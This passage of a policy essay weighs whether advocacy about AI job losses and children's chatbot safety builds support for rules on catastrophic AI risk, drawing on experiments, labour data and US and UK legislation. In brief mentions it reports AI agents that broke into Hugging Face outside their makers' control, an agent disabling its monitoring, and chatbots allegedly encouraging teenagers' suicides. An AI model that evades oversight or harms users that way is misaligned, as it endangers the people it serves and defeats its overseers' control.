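| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
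| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
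| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines about existential risk made it seem slightly more credible, raising ratings by 0.28 on a five-point scale, or 7% of the scale's range. Ratings of immediate harms mostly rose slightly too, but only one of those increases is clearly distinguishable from chance. The only fall, in the second experiment, was very close to the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not reappear in the larger third experiment.

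These results are good evidence that reading about catastrophe doesn't make people much less concerned about present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they don't show how funders or regulators divide their attention. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

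*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites the experiments to support leading with nearer harms, on the grounds that concerns "stack". But finding that concern carries over from catastrophe to nearer harms would not establish that it also carries over in the other direction. A driver who learns that a bridge might collapse may well become warier of its potholes, but learning about the potholes is much less likely to make that driver fear a collapse.

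### Do worries bundle together or compete?

Advocates who expect carry-over usually assume that people who worry about one AI harm tend to worry about others too. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz defends this view in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, arguing that learning of a new danger in something doesn't normally make its other dangers less scary, and often makes them more so. Mowshowitz thinks Hoes and Gilardi's results clearly show that warnings of catastrophe raise concern about immediate harms, but the adjusted figures don't support a claim that strong.

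The rival hypothesis is that people have a limited capacity for worry. In one version, attention to jobs leaves less for catastrophe. In another, people can worry about both, but action on one reduces the pressure to act on the other. This is why Trippenbach and colleagues worry about campaigns that end in parental controls.

A reader who replied to Mowshowitz gave a reason to expect this asymmetry. People who fear catastrophe may want to halt the development of more powerful AI, which would also prevent or delay many nearer harms. But someone who thinks the real problem is biased or market-disrupting AI will try to solve that, and may draw money and talent away from work on catastrophe. Development could then continue as long as the systems didn't show that fault.

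Survey evidence is more favorable to bundling, at least as a description of what people say. In *What's scaring people about AI*, Travis M. reports a Clearer Thinking study in which 403 American adults rated 16 concerns about AI. On average, they were at least "somewhat concerned" about all of them except the possibility that AI systems could suffer. Job losses ranked fourth, and giving up more and more control to AI ranked seventh. People can evidently worry about many things at once. But some people may express concern about nearly anything a survey describes, which would produce the same pattern without one worry causing another.

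Hoes and Gilardi found some evidence that participants did not treat existential and immediate risks as a single worry. They used factor analysis, which finds answers that tend to rise and fall together, and answers about the two kinds of risk fell into separate groups. The two concerns could still be related.

Neither body of evidence tests the relief version of limited worry, because nobody in these studies saw a problem being solved. That version should concern reframers most, since it predicts that a successful campaign could hurt its own cause. Researchers could test it fairly easily by telling half of a sample that their government had just passed a strict law on children's chatbots, then asking everyone how urgently the government should act on loss of control.

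### The missing experiment

Hoes and Gilardi's public data may allow a basic test of carry-over. Some participants read headlines only about immediate harms, and every group rated existential risks. The article doesn't report whether those headlines changed the ratings, but another researcher could check.

Other randomised experiments don't show whether concern about a nearer harm carries over to catastrophe, because they measured something else. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports no separate measure of concern about catastrophe. Social Change Lab's trial measured willingness to act. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) studied beliefs about AI's economic effects among 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy.

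Even the comparison in Hoes and Gilardi's data would show only whether concern spreads by itself. An advocate using an entry point also makes the connection explicitly. Testing that requires four groups: one that hears nothing, one that hears a story about a chatbot and a child, one that hears an argument about loss of control, and one that hears the story followed by the argument.

Suppose the four groups' average concern about catastrophe were 4.0, 4.1, 4.8 and 5.5 out of ten. The story alone would have added 0.1, so almost no concern would have carried over by itself. The argument would have added 0.8 without the story and 1.4 after it, which would make the story a useful entry point. But if the last group had scored 4.9, the story would not have increased the argument's effect. Engagious tested only the equivalent of the fourth group, so it couldn't distinguish these outcomes.

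Carry-over can also fail because the message doesn't raise concern about the nearer harm. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 survey experiment in which participants read that AI able to replace many kinds of workers would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Even the earliest date barely changed how much they worried about losing work or when they expected it to happen.

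AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* reports University of Vienna research on how fear of losing jobs to AI can make people think less of democracy. A campaign for government regulation of AI could lose more from this effect than it gains from the fear.

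## Can job loss lead people to worry about losing control of AI?

The argument linking job loss to catastrophe is probably more developed than the argument for any other nearer harm. Some researchers argue that if AI takes over most human work, people will lose control of their societies because nobody needs their labour any more. If that is right, an advocate who starts with jobs can move on to loss of control without changing the subject. But the argument applies only to a particular kind of job loss, and most of the job losses people have seen so far are of other kinds.

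### From lost wages to lost leverage

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that institutions treat people fairly well partly because they need them. Employers need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%.

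People have bargaining power when others depend on their work. In 2023, for example, American screenwriters went on strike for nearly five months and won limits on how studios could use AI. The studios needed the writers' scripts. If AI could have written scripts that audiences liked just as much, the studios could have waited for the writers to run out of money.

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to work that machines couldn't do. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could compete with people across nearly all cognitive work, which would leave much less work for them to move on to. As wages fell, people would lose the power to strike and much of their power as customers. Governments would collect more of their revenue from AI profits and less from workers, so they would have less reason to educate citizens or listen to them. If AI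 also did the work of police and soldiers, governments would no longer have to worry about police and soldiers refusing orders. Any company or country that insisted on having people make decisions would risk falling behind competitors that didn't.

People as a whole could lose the ability to change course even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction, if people could no longer afford land, energy and other necessities.

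AI that can do many kinds of work by itself could replace workers, and the same abilities could make it hard to control, even if people kept their bargaining power. A law firm that gives its paralegals a tool for drafting letters may need fewer paralegals, but someone still reads the letters. To replace all its paralegals, the firm would need an agent that could read case files, write to the other side, pay court fees and deal with surprises without anyone checking each step. After a few years, there might be nobody left at the firm who knew the cases well enough to notice that the agent was doing something wrong.

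### Where the argument breaks

Job loss and loss of control can each happen without the other. Ordinary automation destroys jobs, but engineers can still switch it off, as they could the automatic exchanges that replaced most telephone operators. The agents that broke into Hugging Face acted outside their makers' control at a time when American unemployment was low.

The bargaining argument also requires enormous job loss. If AI took one job in ten, the other nine workers could still strike and all ten could still vote, and politicians would probably give them more attention than before. To argue that layoffs will lead to the end of human control, an advocate has to forecast that AI will do nearly everything and that people won't find new work. Layoffs alone are poor evidence for that forecast.

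Oil states offer some evidence about what happens when governments don't need their citizens' taxes. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such governments can be less answerable to the public. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) applies the same comparison to AI, but claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong about the last two. Saudi Arabia illustrates the point better without the claim about poverty, since many of its citizens live comfortably but have little say in how the country is run. Norway is a counterexample, with a great deal of oil and a healthy democracy. But it was a democracy before it found the oil, so the institutions a country has when the money arrives may matter a lot.

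Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios leave out conflict. Their many feedback loops all make things worse and none slows the process, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička thinks this is implausible, given how people have responded to technology in the past. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture in favour of replacing people. It is hard to know who is right, but campaigns about jobs are an early example of the opposition Jedlička expects, so it matters whether warnings about jobs lead people to act.

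### What a warning about jobs changed

Battiston and colleagues tested this in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. In a preregistered experiment in October and early November 2024, they randomly assigned 11,418 American, German and Italian participants to read nothing or one of three short speeches by a fictitious politician. The pessimistic speech predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. The optimistic speech predicted new jobs and higher productivity, and promised to promote AI. The balanced speech called the future uncertain and promised to do both.

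The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene, and whether participants would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the speeches. The first row of the table shows the answers of people who read nothing, and the other rows show how each speech changed those answers.

| Speech | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 45% |
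| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | +0.8 points (not statistically significant) |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |

The pessimistic speech, which warned about jobs, made people more likely to want the government to act but had no clear effect on whether they would sign anything. The results for signing are compatible with anything from a fall of about two points to a rise of about three. The reduction in the paper's subtitle, "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential", came from the optimistic and balanced speeches.

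The warning also did little to direct people towards particular policies. All three speeches, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for redistribution, education and constraints on big technology companies. The speeches did not change how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs, which fits the University of California experiment, where even an early date for powerful AI barely increased that worry. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared. Reading a three-paragraph speech once may not be enough to have a lasting effect, especially with an American election in between.

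The balanced speech is a problem for honest advocates, since admitting that AI might also create good jobs seems to make people less willing to sign. But a petition that admits uncertainty can evidently still attract the few who follow through. Only about 3% of participants signed a petition on the website, and 52% of those signatures went to the balanced petition, compared with 36% for the pessimistic one. The signatures couldn't be traced back to the speeches, so we don't know what persuaded these people.

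None of the speeches mentioned loss of control, so the experiment shows only that a warning about jobs can create some demand for government action, at least briefly.

### How many jobs has AI taken?

An advocate who uses jobs to introduce loss of control also needs the claim about jobs to be true. The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI. The report found that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have had if growth had continued at its 2005 to 2019 pace. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came mostly from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

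According to the report, higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree may explain some of the gap. RAISE US has no obvious reason to be hostile to the industry, since *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among the group's partners. But RAISE US has more than $500 million to spend on retraining and similar programmes, which gives it a reason to think workers will need them.

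Other analysts have found less effect on jobs. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the Yale Budget Lab found no clear effect on employment in October. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) found slower real wage growth in the occupations that use AI most, but no detectable effect on employment up to 2025. If this is right, the main harm to workers so far has been to their pay, and campaigns about layoffs have missed it. Goldman Sachs economists cited in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) think a wave of AI layoffs has yet to arrive and expect larger effects after 2027.

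Employers' explanations for layoffs are not much help in judging how many jobs AI has eliminated. Employers attributed 112,713 job cuts to AI, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). But Colliander (2026), in *Här slår AI mot jobben*, reports that planned American layoffs in the first eight months of the year were the lowest in four years, even though AI was the most common reason given. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who writes about the politics of AI, told the podcast ChinaTalk that some companies blame AI because it makes a convenient story. Investors respond better to hearing that a company is adopting AI than to hearing that it hired too many people.

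An advocate who says that AI has destroyed 1.5 million jobs therefore claims more than the people who calculated the figure did. A listener who discovers this has good reason to doubt the much harder claim about losing control of AI. Evidence on entry-level work supports the argument better than a count of layoffs does. Irwin and Brown report that in industries with widespread AI use, the share of job postings at entry level was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while it barely changed across the wider economy. This resembles Kulveit and colleagues' prediction that companies would stop investing in human skills they expected AI to replace, though the decline could have other causes.

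### Who is making the argument?

Senator Bernie Sanders is the best-known American politician to argue about AI in terms of jobs. Chueri and Törnberg (2026) note in *Meeting the Coming Wave* that in October 2025 Sanders released a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade. A few months later, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a national moratorium on new AI data centres. Sanders has also heard the case about extinction directly from Yudkowsky and Soares, whom he met in February 2026, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

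The same article quotes two organisers who want to start with everyday concerns, for somewhat different reasons. John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, worries mainly about extinction and openly uses nearer harms as a way into that subject, calling them "side roads". Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First sees problems with jobs, surveillance and data centres as symptoms of billionaires and executives gathering enormous power without being accountable to anyone.

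McCoy's diagnosis has a lot in common with gradual disempowerment, since both are about ordinary people losing influence, but it suggests a different remedy. If the problem is that billionaires control AI, giving control to an elected government would solve it. But a change of owner would not be enough if nobody can reliably control the most capable systems.

Unions have an obvious interest in warning about job loss from AI, as the screenwriters' strike showed. Some populists on the American right also warn about it. In November 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, joined the Democrat Mark Warner in proposing that large employers report layoffs caused by AI. Elsewhere, radical-right parties have generally supported adopting AI, even though workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for them. Chueri and Törnberg found this when they analysed about 1.5 million speeches from 33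 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. They also found that the radical left pushed hardest for restrictions.

Across all parties, 55.2% of the responses politicians proposed to AI's effects on work involved promoting or investing in AI. Regulation and restriction made up 21.8%, training 20.6%, and compensation for workers 2.3%. These figures describe speeches rather than laws, and opposition parties favoured regulation more than governments did. But advocates who get politicians talking about AI and jobs can expect many of them to conclude that their country needs to adopt more AI faster.

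### Which jobs policies reduce catastrophic risk?

Layoff reporting would improve the evidence, which would be useful because analysts disagree so much. But on its own it would miss people whom companies never hired, and it wouldn't show whether a model was safe. Leicht argues that governments also need data from AI companies on how customers use their models, especially whether AI is helping workers or replacing them. Officials who regularly received this data would understand the technology better, which might also help with safety.

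Income support is a better answer to the version of the argument in which people can no longer feed themselves. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a path on which AI displaces workers until they can't afford to survive, and concludes that much of the protection would have to come from meeting people's basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues find income support less reassuring, because people who depended on the state for their income would have money but no bargaining power, and the state would have gained power over them.

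The same goes for Leicht's own tentative suggestion, a subsidy for hiring junior workers. Leicht wants it to stop companies from skipping a generation of trainees they will later need as experienced staff, and it might do that well. But if AI could eventually do the experienced jobs too, the subsidy would pay companies to employ people they didn't need. Those people would earn a wage, but their employers would have no reason to fear a strike.

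Leicht thinks public equity stakes, in which the government owns part of the AI companies, would backfire, though they look more promising because citizens would share in the profits even if they had no work. Suppose a government owned 10% of an AI company worth $1 trillion. If its regulator delayed a dangerous model and the shares fell by a fifth, the government would lose $20 billion and have a strong reason not to delay the next one. That makes this the only proposal here that could clearly increase catastrophic risk. A stake in a much broader range of companies would weaken that incentive, but Leicht argues that it would amount to a complicated version of corporate income tax, which governments already know how to collect.

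Another option is a token tax, which charges companies according to how much AI they use. *Position* argues that governments should introduce one before they stop depending on workers' taxes and lose their reason to care about workers. Leicht replies that the tax would penalise a company that kept all its staff and gave them AI tools. The tax would reduce catastrophic risk only if it slowed the development of dangerous models, and a tax on customers would do that indirectly at best.

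### Slowing the wrong thing

The weakness of these policies is part of a broader warning in Leicht's 2025 series of essays on AI and jobs. Leicht argued that political support was building for a policy platform that did not yet exist, and that AI's effects on work would look normal before they looked existential. This is a problem for anyone using job loss to raise concern about losing control of AI, because public anger may peak while AI still resembles ordinary automation, and politicians will then write laws for ordinary automation.

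Leicht also fears that a populist movement that takes up everyone's complaints about AI will drop existential risk. McCoy answers in Transformer that Congress will pass something anyway, and that the organised groups that take part will decide what it contains. Both could be right, since safety advocates might need the coalition to get any law passed and still see their own concerns dropped first.

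Leicht's strongest point is that people worried about jobs and people worried about losing control of AI would want to slow down different things. If unemployment reached 10%, Leicht told ChinaTalk, voters would demand that companies stop putting AI into workplaces, but not necessarily that they stop building better models. Companies could comply by keeping their most capable models for internal use, where some of the worst risks arise. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test, so a ban on selling AI to employers wouldn't have stopped them.

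An equally serious problem is that a policy that reduces the risk of catastrophe can threaten jobs. Leicht is open to a coordinated slowdown in which companies use less of their computing power to train new models and more to run the ones they have. That might well make catastrophe less likely, but it would also put more AI into offices, which is what workers worried about their jobs joined the coalition to prevent.

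An outright halt to AI development would strain the coalition most. Leicht expects an indefinite halt to crash the stock market and derail the American economy, because so much investment now depends on AI. People who had joined the campaign to save their jobs would be asked to risk losing them in a recession. Those who feared extinction would accept that risk, but many of the others would leave the coalition.

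A supporter of a halt could answer that economies recover from recessions, but workers might never recover from AI that does everything better than they can. The supporter could add that some of the investment may pay off only if AI replaces a great many people, in which case protecting the boom is not the same as protecting jobs. Both answers are reasonable, but they will persuade only workers who already accept that AI could make nearly everyone dispensable. Milder measures, such as requiring safety tests before release, are less likely to cause a recession and so would strain the coalition much less.

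## Does child safety lead to rules for the most powerful models?

Parents who want companies to test chatbots before children use them want something close to what people who fear an AI catastrophe want. Legislators have also been unusually willing to act on child safety. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills across 37 American states. But a law can protect a child from a chatbot without affecting how anyone builds or tests a frontier model, so whether these bills lead to rules for frontier models depends largely on what they require.

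### Two deaths

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users converse with fictional characters. Fortune (2025) reported that his mother was suing the company over what she called an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship between the chatbot and her son. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. Such claims are hard to prove because suicide rarely has a single cause. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle the Florida case in January 2026, so no jury will decide it.

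Politically, each case offered a victim people could picture, a company to blame, and a written record of what the chatbot had told the boy. Both boys' parents testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025. The following April, bereaved parents watched a committee approve a federal bill, according to Senator Hawley's office in *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026).

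Officials responded quickly. The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids* reports that in September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots used as companions, and California's attorney general told OpenAI of "serious concerns" about children using its products. OpenAI and Meta announced changes to how their chatbots respond to teenagers in distress.

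Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* cites a poll in which 90% of Americans wanted Congress to prioritize protecting children from AI over tech-sector growth. Few people would choose growth over protecting children, so the poll is better evidence that child-safety laws are hard to oppose than that voters consider them a high priority. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, told Transformer that concern for children had brought safety into a debate that had been about beating China.

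### What the laws require

California's SB 243 is among the first American laws on chatbots. State senators Steve Padilla and Josh Becker introduced it in January 2025, before Raine's death, and it gained attention afterwards, according to Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots*. Companies' main duties, as listed by CalMatters (2025), are to watch for signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to help, remind users that they are talking to a machine, take reasonable steps to keep sexually explicit content from children, and prompt children to take breaks. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, was a little harsh in calling the law "basically a Nothing Burger", because it also lets people sue if a violation injures them and, from July 2027, makes companies report each year how often they refer users to crisis services.

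Common Sense Media had sponsored a stronger bill, AB 1064. An early version would have required AI developers to put their products through a safety audit. The state Senate then narrowed the bill to a ban on offering children any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or engage in sexually explicit interactions, according to the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, warning that it could become a total ban on children using such products. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, replied in Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) that educational tools would still have been legal. Common Sense Media blamed the veto on a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025).

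Newsom had a point, regardless of the lobbying. A general-purpose chatbot can produce almost any text, so a company would struggle to show that its chatbot could not foreseeably say something terrible. Audits might have worked better, because an auditor can measure how often a chatbot fails and a regulator can set an acceptable failure rate. PYMNTS's *California Tops States for AI and Social Platforms Accountability Rules* describes a later ballot initiative by Steyer and a former US surgeon general, Vivek Murthy, that would require independent audits of AI tools aimed at young people. In 2026 Padilla and Bauer-Kahan worked together on a new chatbot bill, SB 1119. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) shows that the state Senate passed it 39 to 0 in May and the Assembly passed an amended version on 31 August.

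The federal GUARD Act would protect children mainly by banning AI companions for minors. It would also make every chatbot disclose that it isn't human, and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them towards self-harm or violence. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously in April 2026, but the full Senate had yet to vote by late June, according to *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) from ITIF, a technology think tank. ITIF argues that the bill would restrict free speech and deny children useful tutors and coaches. Civil liberties groups also find the bill's language too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

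The House and Senate disagree about children's online safety more generally. The House passed a package in June, as PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported. In August a Senate committee advanced four rival proposals, some on chatbots, and Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators considered the House package "toothless".

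Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires companies that run online services to assess and reduce the risks of illegal content and of material that harms children, and lets the regulator, Ofcom, fine them up to 10% of their worldwide revenue. Parliament wrote it mainly for social media and search engines, so a chatbot that only answered one user at a time could fall outside it. In 2026, after the scandal over Grok's sexualised deepfakes, the government extended the Act to AI chatbots.

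| Measure | Main approach | Latest stage | Parts that could extend to catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 (California) | Warnings, crisis referrals, limits on content | In force since January 2026 | Lawsuits, yearly reports |
| AB 1064, early version | Safety audits | Dropped in 2025 | Audits |
| AB 1064, final version | Ban on chatbots that could foreseeably harm children | Vetoed in October 2025 | Testing, but only indirectly |
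| GUARD Act (federal) | Ban on AI companions for minors, penalties | Awaiting a Senate vote in late June 2026 | Almost none |
| Online Safety Act (UK) | Risk assessments, rules on content, fines | Extended to chatbots in 2026 | Risk assessments, the regulator's powers |

### What could reach a frontier model?

Age checks can't reduce the risk of losing control of AI, because an AI agent that evades its developers does so whatever the age of its users. They wouldn't do much about misuse either, since most people capable of building a biological weapon are adults. A ban on companion chatbots for minors has the same limits. Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) describes a bill that New York's legislature passed in June, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation. A company could comply by withdrawing its companion chatbot from minors without changing the underlying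 model.

Testing before release has much more potential. Weiss compares it to testing a child's car seat, and thinks that requiring developers to look for any harm their product might do would also help with weapons and loss of control. Once a law gives outside testers access to a model and the power to delay its release, legislators can add tests for other dangers without creating a new system. But the new tests would need different experts, because a psychologist who can judge how a chatbot answers a suicidal teenager can't judge whether its advice on growing a virus would work. Tests before release would also come too late to prevent harm from internal use, as at Hugging Face.

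An incident-reporting law could cover both kinds of harm if it required companies to report any serious unexpected behaviour by their AI systems. SB 243's annual count of crisis referrals is too narrow, because a company could report the number accurately without mentioning that an agent had disabled its monitoring.

Lawsuits can address harms that legislators didn't predict. If courts treat a dangerous chatbot as a defective product, developers have a reason to look for other defects before someone else finds them. According to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue AI developers in October 2026, on the same day that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a plan for catastrophic risks. Still, the threat of damages is a weak deterrent against a disaster too big for any company to pay for,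 and it is no deterrent if the disaster would leave no survivors to sue.

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, told Transformer that he worried about "a patchwork of different laws targeting different risks in different ways", which could leave some dangerous behaviour unregulated. He would prefer federal transparency and audit requirements for frontier companies that cover risks to children among others. Ambrose (2026), writing for ITIF in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, also warns of a patchwork, but on the grounds that it would complicate compliance and still fail to protect children. A single federal law could in principle satisfy both Brundage and ITIF, though they would want different things in it.

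Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, favors regulating how companies design their products, because rules aimed at particular harms miss the ones nobody has thought of. She points out that adults are also vulnerable to chatbots that flatter and manipulate them. This is a good argument for protecting everyone from such chatbots, but only a partial one for rules on catastrophic risk, since a company could stop its chatbot from flattering people and still be unable to control a more capable agent.

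A law also has to cover the right products. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to write state child-safety rules so that they exempt some of the companies' key products. If those include the general-purpose assistants that run on frontier models, even a strict testing rule would not cover the systems that matter most for catastrophic risk.

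### The fight over the moratorium

Child-safety groups and AI safety groups worked together best when they were trying to block a policy. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a moratorium that would have kept states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Overriding state law with federal law is called preemption. The moratorium threatened rules on both children's chatbots and frontier models. Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress to object, and Common Sense Media campaigned against the moratorium alongside AI safety groups such as Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation.

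Child safety mattered most in the final days. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee who had long supported online protections for children, negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate. Under the compromise, the moratorium would have lasted five years and exempted child-safety laws that didn't place too heavy a burden on AI. Advocates objected that this condition made the exemption nearly worthless, and Blackburn abandoned the deal. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

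The opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, since Cruz also voted for removal once the deal had collapsed. It is hard to say how much the safety groups contributed. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht credits popular opposition, voiced by Blackburn and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, and argues that it worked because senators believed it was genuine. This account is plausible, though it suits the essay's case against trying to build a mass movement. A child-safety group and a group worried about extinction could both oppose the provision without agreeing on what a good law would contain.

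### Trading one protection for another

Preemption soon returned in forms that could divide the two groups. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. It also called for a federal bill that would override those laws but leave state child-safety laws alone. That exception gave child-safety groups less reason to defend state rules on frontier models. Six months later, ABC News reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) that states were increasingly regulating AI anyway.

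The White House then offered a more explicit trade. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) describes a proposal to block state AI laws for three years in exchange for the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill against unauthorised digital replicas of people, and age verification. Blackburn, whose change of mind had helped defeat the moratorium, was leading the work on the text. Someone who cared only about children might reasonably accept this deal, but someone who feared catastrophe would lose the state laws on frontier models and get nothing in that list to replace them.

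A different draft that month offered them more. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed freezing state laws on AI development for three years while requiring twice-yearly audits of the leading AI companies, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Whether that would be a good trade depends on how thorough the audits are and what happens when a company fails one. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought the plan did too little about advanced AI.

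By September senators were discussing catastrophic risk directly. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes talks between Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Senate majority leader, John Thune. Their bill would require developers to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophes, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The talks stalled by the end of the month. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

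### Did one set of rules lead to the other?

The same Cruz committee offers some evidence that child safety can delay rules on frontier models. Cruz had cancelled an earlier session on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. That may not have been his real reason, and there was still no agreed bill on catastrophic risk in September. But committees have limited time, and child safety is popular enough to be a convenient reason for postponing more contentious AI legislation.

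Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill for a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI systems in September 2025, about a month before they introduced the GUARD Act. That order weakens what would otherwise look like a better example of child safety leading to rules for advanced AI. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that when the senators pressed for a vote on the evaluation bill a year later, they cited AI agents that had hacked into public websites and systems. By then, Trump was calling the idea of an AI takeover a hoax, and the Speaker of the House was warning against smothering innovation.

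California also regulated catastrophic risk separately from child safety, without needing a child-safety law first. Two weeks before signing SB 243, the child-safety law, Newsom signed SB 53, which makes large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and report serious safety incidents. Supporters of SB 53 argued for it largely on the basis of catastrophic risk.

Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, works openly on both child safety and frontier models. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, while still at school, to help young people influence AI policy. It has campaigned against AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and it also backed SB 1047, a more demanding frontier-model bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Leicht praises Encode for combining a youth identity with a specific issue, and wants more organisations that speak for a narrow constituency. One advantage Leicht sees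 in such groups is that a controversy over AI safety is less likely to damage them if people don't mainly associate them with AI safety. Encode gives up some of that protection by campaigning publicly on frontier models, but a parent who supports its work on children can easily find out what else it wants.

### Is the Online Safety Act a precedent?

Some advocates see the Online Safety Act as proof that concern about a narrow harm can lead to a broad and lasting framework. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017 after seeing a lot of online material about self-harm and suicide. Her father campaigned for tougher rules, and in 2022 a coroner found that online content had contributed to her death. The Act that followed covers terrorism and fraud as well as harm to children. Ministers can add offences to its priority list, and Ofcom can revise its codes of practice without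 a new Act of Parliament. On this view, a law about chatbots and children could likewise grow to cover frontier models.

The government had published a green paper on internet safety a month before Molly died, and its 2019 proposals already covered terrorism and disinformation. Her case made the law more urgent and much harder to abandon, but ministers had planned a broad law early on. Public support for protecting children did not stop them from narrowing it later. In November 2022 the government kept the protections for children and dropped the duties on content that was legal but harmful to adults, after critics called those duties a threat to free speech.

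The Act has lasted so far, despite a repeal petition with more than half a million signatures and age checks that people can avoid by using a VPN to disguise their location. Parliament debated repeal and rejected it, and the government strengthened the law in 2026. This is fairly good evidence that concern for child safety can keep a regulator operating, although the Act is only three years old.

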